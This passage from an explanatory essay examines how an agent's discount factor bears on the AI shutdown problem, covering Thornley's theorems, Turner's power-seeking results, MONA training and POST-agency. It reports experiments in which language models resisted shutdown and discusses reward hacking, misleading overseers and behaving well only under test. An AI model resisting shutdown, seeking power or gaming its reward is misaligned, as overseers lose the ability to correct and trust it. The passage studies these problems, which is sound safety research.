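Thornley considers impatient agents a promising idea, but only if influencing the button always requires more reward than the agent would give up. In the opening example, it would have to require more than 9 at γ = 0.9.

Discounting alone doesn't limit how much reward the agent would give up now, because for any fixed γ above zero, some later reward is large enough to make up for it. The agent will give up c now for a reward of X in d steps whenever X is above c/γ^d. X has to be above 1,024c at γ = 0.5 with a delay of 10 steps, and above about 38,000c at γ = 0.9 with a delay of 100 steps.

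Capping the reward at 1 per step limits how much reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown to γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.4 this is 0.67, so an agent earning 1 per step wouldn't give up one step's reward to keep all its future rewards. But it also wouldn't take on any useful project that required giving up one step's reward, and it would still avoid shutdown if that meant giving up only a little reward.

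Another approach, proposed by Stuart Armstrong in 2015, is to add a correcting term to the agent's goals so that pressing the button never makes it better or worse off. This violates the first of the six conditions. Thornley sees some promise in it, but cites earlier work showing that such agents can still fail to be shutdownable. Errors in the correction are also more serious when the agent is more patient. In the opening example, the agent would need compensation of γ/(1−γ) for shutting down. If the compensation were 1% too low, the agent would still give up as much as 0.09 to keep running at γ = 0.9, but almost 10 at γ = 0.999. If it were 1% too high, the agent would give up the same amounts to shut down.

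### After a request to stop

Philosophers have challenged several of Thornley's conditions, including transitivity. For the shutdown problem, the most important dispute is about the third condition, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button.

Thornley considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but sees no way to confirm that the dislike would cover every kind of interference or be strong enough to withstand a large temptation. The third theorem shows that a more patient agent will give up more to get the outcome it prefers, which makes both problems worse.

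Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that respects people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. After the request, it cares whether it interferes, so the third condition fails.

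Even an agent that doesn't value obedience can treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing to run would do harm. This is the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

How strong the evidence has to be can depend on γ. Suppose that carrying on safely is worth 1 per step from the next step on. After the request, the agent thinks with probability p that carrying on would instead cause a single loss of 1,000 at the next step and earn nothing after that. It should stop if p is above

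1/(1 + 1000(1−γ)).

If the harm is a loss of 10 at every step forever, the agent should stop when p is above 1/11, whatever its discount factor.

| γ | Probability of harm needed, single loss of 1,000 | Probability of harm needed, loss of 10 per step forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

A more patient agent therefore needs stronger evidence before it will stop to avoid a one-off harm, but not a lasting one. Thorstad's paper is about existential catastrophes, which are permanent, so in these cases the reply works at every γ, provided the agent counts the harm as a loss. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents not to care about the harm has to defend that assumption, and that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

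*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as a game in which the agent assists a person. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for any loss of another. The ladder of sensitive optimality is an example, because no advantage in bias can make up for a lower gain. If an agent ranked compliance above reward in this way, no reward could lead it to resist shutdown, however close γ was to one. But it would also give up any amount of useful work to make disobeying even slightly less likely.

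### Keeping options open

Thornley's theorems start from the agent's preferences. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask instead how many of the goals an agent might have would favour avoiding shutdown. They measure the power of a state s by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

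Here V*(s) is the highest discounted value the agent can achieve from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. The first factor keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, because the agent gets the same random reward forever. If the agent can choose freely between two states and stay in either, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of the two rewards. If it can stay in the first state but visit the second only every other step, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from zero to one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that impatient optimal policies may tend to gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal policies may tend to gather long-term power.

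Some of the theorems hold at every γ, but they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, including its timing. As γ goes to one, the timing of the early steps stops mattering. Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. For average-optimal policies, at least as many arrangements favour ending up outside a given final state as favour staying in it. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

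A small example shows how patience matters. The shutdown state is one step away, and three other final states are two steps away, through a waypoint that has a reward of 0. The rewards of the four final states are again independent and uniformly distributed. Once the agent reaches a final state, it receives that state's reward at every step.

Let x be the reward for shutdown and y the highest of the other three. Shutdown is worth γx/(1−γ) and the longer route is worth γ²y/(1−γ), so the agent avoids shutdown if x is below γy. For a given y, this has probability γy. The average value of y is 3/4, so the overall probability is

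3γ/4.

Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions only if γ is above 2/3. At lower discount factors, shutting down is optimal for most of them because the shutdown state is closer.

The threshold depends on the waypoint giving no reward. If the waypoint's reward is also uniform and independent, the probability becomes 1/2 + γ/4, which is above 1/2 for every positive γ.

| γ | Avoids shutdown, waypoint pays 0 | Avoids shutdown, waypoint pays a random reward |
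|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| 0.99 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| limit as γ goes to one | 0.750 | 0.750 |

As γ approaches 1, both probabilities approach the share of final states beyond the waypoint. A longer route without reward requires a more patient agent. If the three states are 10 steps further away than shutdown, rather than one step, γ has to be above 0.960. At 100 steps further, it has to be above 0.996.

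The agent in this example knows its reward function and goes straight to the best final state. It doesn't value options for their own sake. The probabilities describe the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the agent's rewards.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ goes to one. So an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so for all γ close enough to one. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. For any one reward function, the Blackwell threshold gives much of the answer. The reward function has finitely many rearrangements, and above the highest of their thresholds, every discount-optimal policy is also average-optimal. But as we saw earlier, no single γ is high enough for all reward functions.

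### From possible goals to trained systems

Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for γ near one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that this doesn't follow from their theorems. POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to help people or save whales can also benefit from having more of it.

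Thorstad also questions whether counting states can predict behaviour. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states in the small example, three quarters of reward functions would favour it in the limit as γ goes to one. If the count were a good guide to behaviour, designers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

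Thorstad's other main objection is that a rearranged reward function may not be one that the agent could easily have ended up with. Someone who would help an old lady across the street isn't lucky to lack the values of a person who would rob her, and a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make any of them more tempting. The model doesn't include training, so it can't be used to work out how likely the different reward functions are.

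Krakovna and Kramár, whose 2023 theorem Thorstad also examines, do include it. They assume that all reward functions that fit an agent's training are equally likely. Suppose the agent, in a new situation, can either shut down or move to another unfamiliar state and stay there. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of these two states gives another that fits the training equally well. With γ close enough to one, the swapped function favours the other state. Adding more such states makes shutdown less and less likely. Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one.

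Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli note that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the analysis to other decision-makers, including some that learn and some that choose at random.

Some trained systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, but the experiments didn't test whether patience was the reason. As Thorstad recounts, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and an instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to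 2%. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. The models may just have been trying to finish their task. Testing whether patience played a part would require varying how much later reward they would lose by being shut down.

### Training for one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training with γ = 0, so that rewards the agent receives at later steps don't count towards an earlier action. The training rewards each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

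Suppose an action lowers the reward now by 0.1 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. Ordinary training favours it whenever γ is above 0.1. MONA favours it only if the overseer rates its later benefit above 0.1. An overseer will probably approve of taking useful notes, but not of an action that only makes the next step's score misleadingly high. Likewise, an agent trained with MONA has no reason to avoid shutdown for the sake of later reward unless the overseer approves of avoiding it.

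Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led to higher measured scores than MONA, but the programs did worse on separate, better tests. In the second, a model had to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, in data built so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The applicant's cash flow, which the model was allowed to use, predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality anyway, while the MONA model got about the best score possible without it.

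The third setting was a small grid world with an adjustable training horizon. With accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended at a horizon of one step and exploited a flaw in the reward at long horizons. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still performed well over a range of horizons without exploiting the flaw. A short horizon here protects the designer from errors in the reward, whereas in the previous section it protected an agent from errors in its model of the world.

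The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues instead rated the first step of the loan task by the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the trained model again learned to use nationality.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise it as one. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have made that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for present systems. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge.

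MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from gaining reward through a single bad action, including one that misleads the overseer. Nor does it guarantee that the trained agent is short-sighted. Models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs, so training on single steps can produce behaviour that spans many steps. Thornley's theorems are about what an agent prefers after training, so MONA avoids them only if short-sighted training leads to short-sighted preferences. If it does, the overseer's approval could prevent the flailing that Thornley expects from an agent without patience, but the agent would be only as far-sighted as its overseer.

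### No preference between a long life and a short one

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness instead of patience. The post *The Shutdown Problem*, subtitled "Incomplete Preferences as a Solution", looks for preferences that training could instil and that would keep agents both shutdownable and useful. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley develops the idea of an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length.

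Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with 5 facts would prefer the long life if it contained a sixth fact, but the proposed agent would still have no preference. This blocks the third theorem at its first step, since the agent doesn't prefer running on or shutting down, and doesn't find them equally good. It can also be as patient as we like when comparing two lives of a thousand steps each.

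Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds in 2026. The agents collected coins and could sometimes extend their lives by moving onto a button. As Thorstad explains, the researchers scored them in two ways:

- Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lifetimes. If P(l) is the probability of lifetime l, the score is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), which is highest when all lifetimes are equally likely.
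- Usefulness is the number of coins collected as a share of the most possible in a life of that length, averaged over the lifetimes the agent chooses.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on these measures and still lose a lot. Suppose a short life allows 1 coin and a long life allows 100. An agent that chooses each life half the time and collects every available coin gets perfect scores, but it averages 50.5 coins when it could always have had 100. The loss grows without limit as the long life offers more coins. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money, since both take as given something that their own choice affects.

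Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Some loss of coins is hard to avoid, because an agent that always chose the 100 coins would be choosing to run longer. But this loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs. If people alone decide when to shut it down, it can collect as many coins as any other agent. How much usefulness the proposal sacrifices therefore depends on how much of an agent's work involves keeping itself running, as when a robot has to recharge its battery.

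### Rules for long-term planning agents

Governments could also restrict patient agents by law. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the earlier paper on curiosity, and several colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They argue that tests can't show that such an agent is safe, because it may recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

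Such a rule needs a definition of "long-term", and a limit on γ wouldn't be enough. At γ = 0.99, the half-weight horizon is 69 steps, which is about a minute for an agent that acts every second and more than two months for one that acts once a day. The effect of γ also depends on how the rewards change over time. If they grow by a ninth at every step, the growth exactly cancels a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent gives all dates equal weight.

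A ban on capable long-term planners would rule out some useful agents, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out long tasks. An agent trained with MONA could work on a project for months if an overseer judged each step by its likely contribution to the project, even though the agent's training gave no weight to later rewards. Whether this is good enough depends on how much better the project would go with plans that the overseer can't evaluate.
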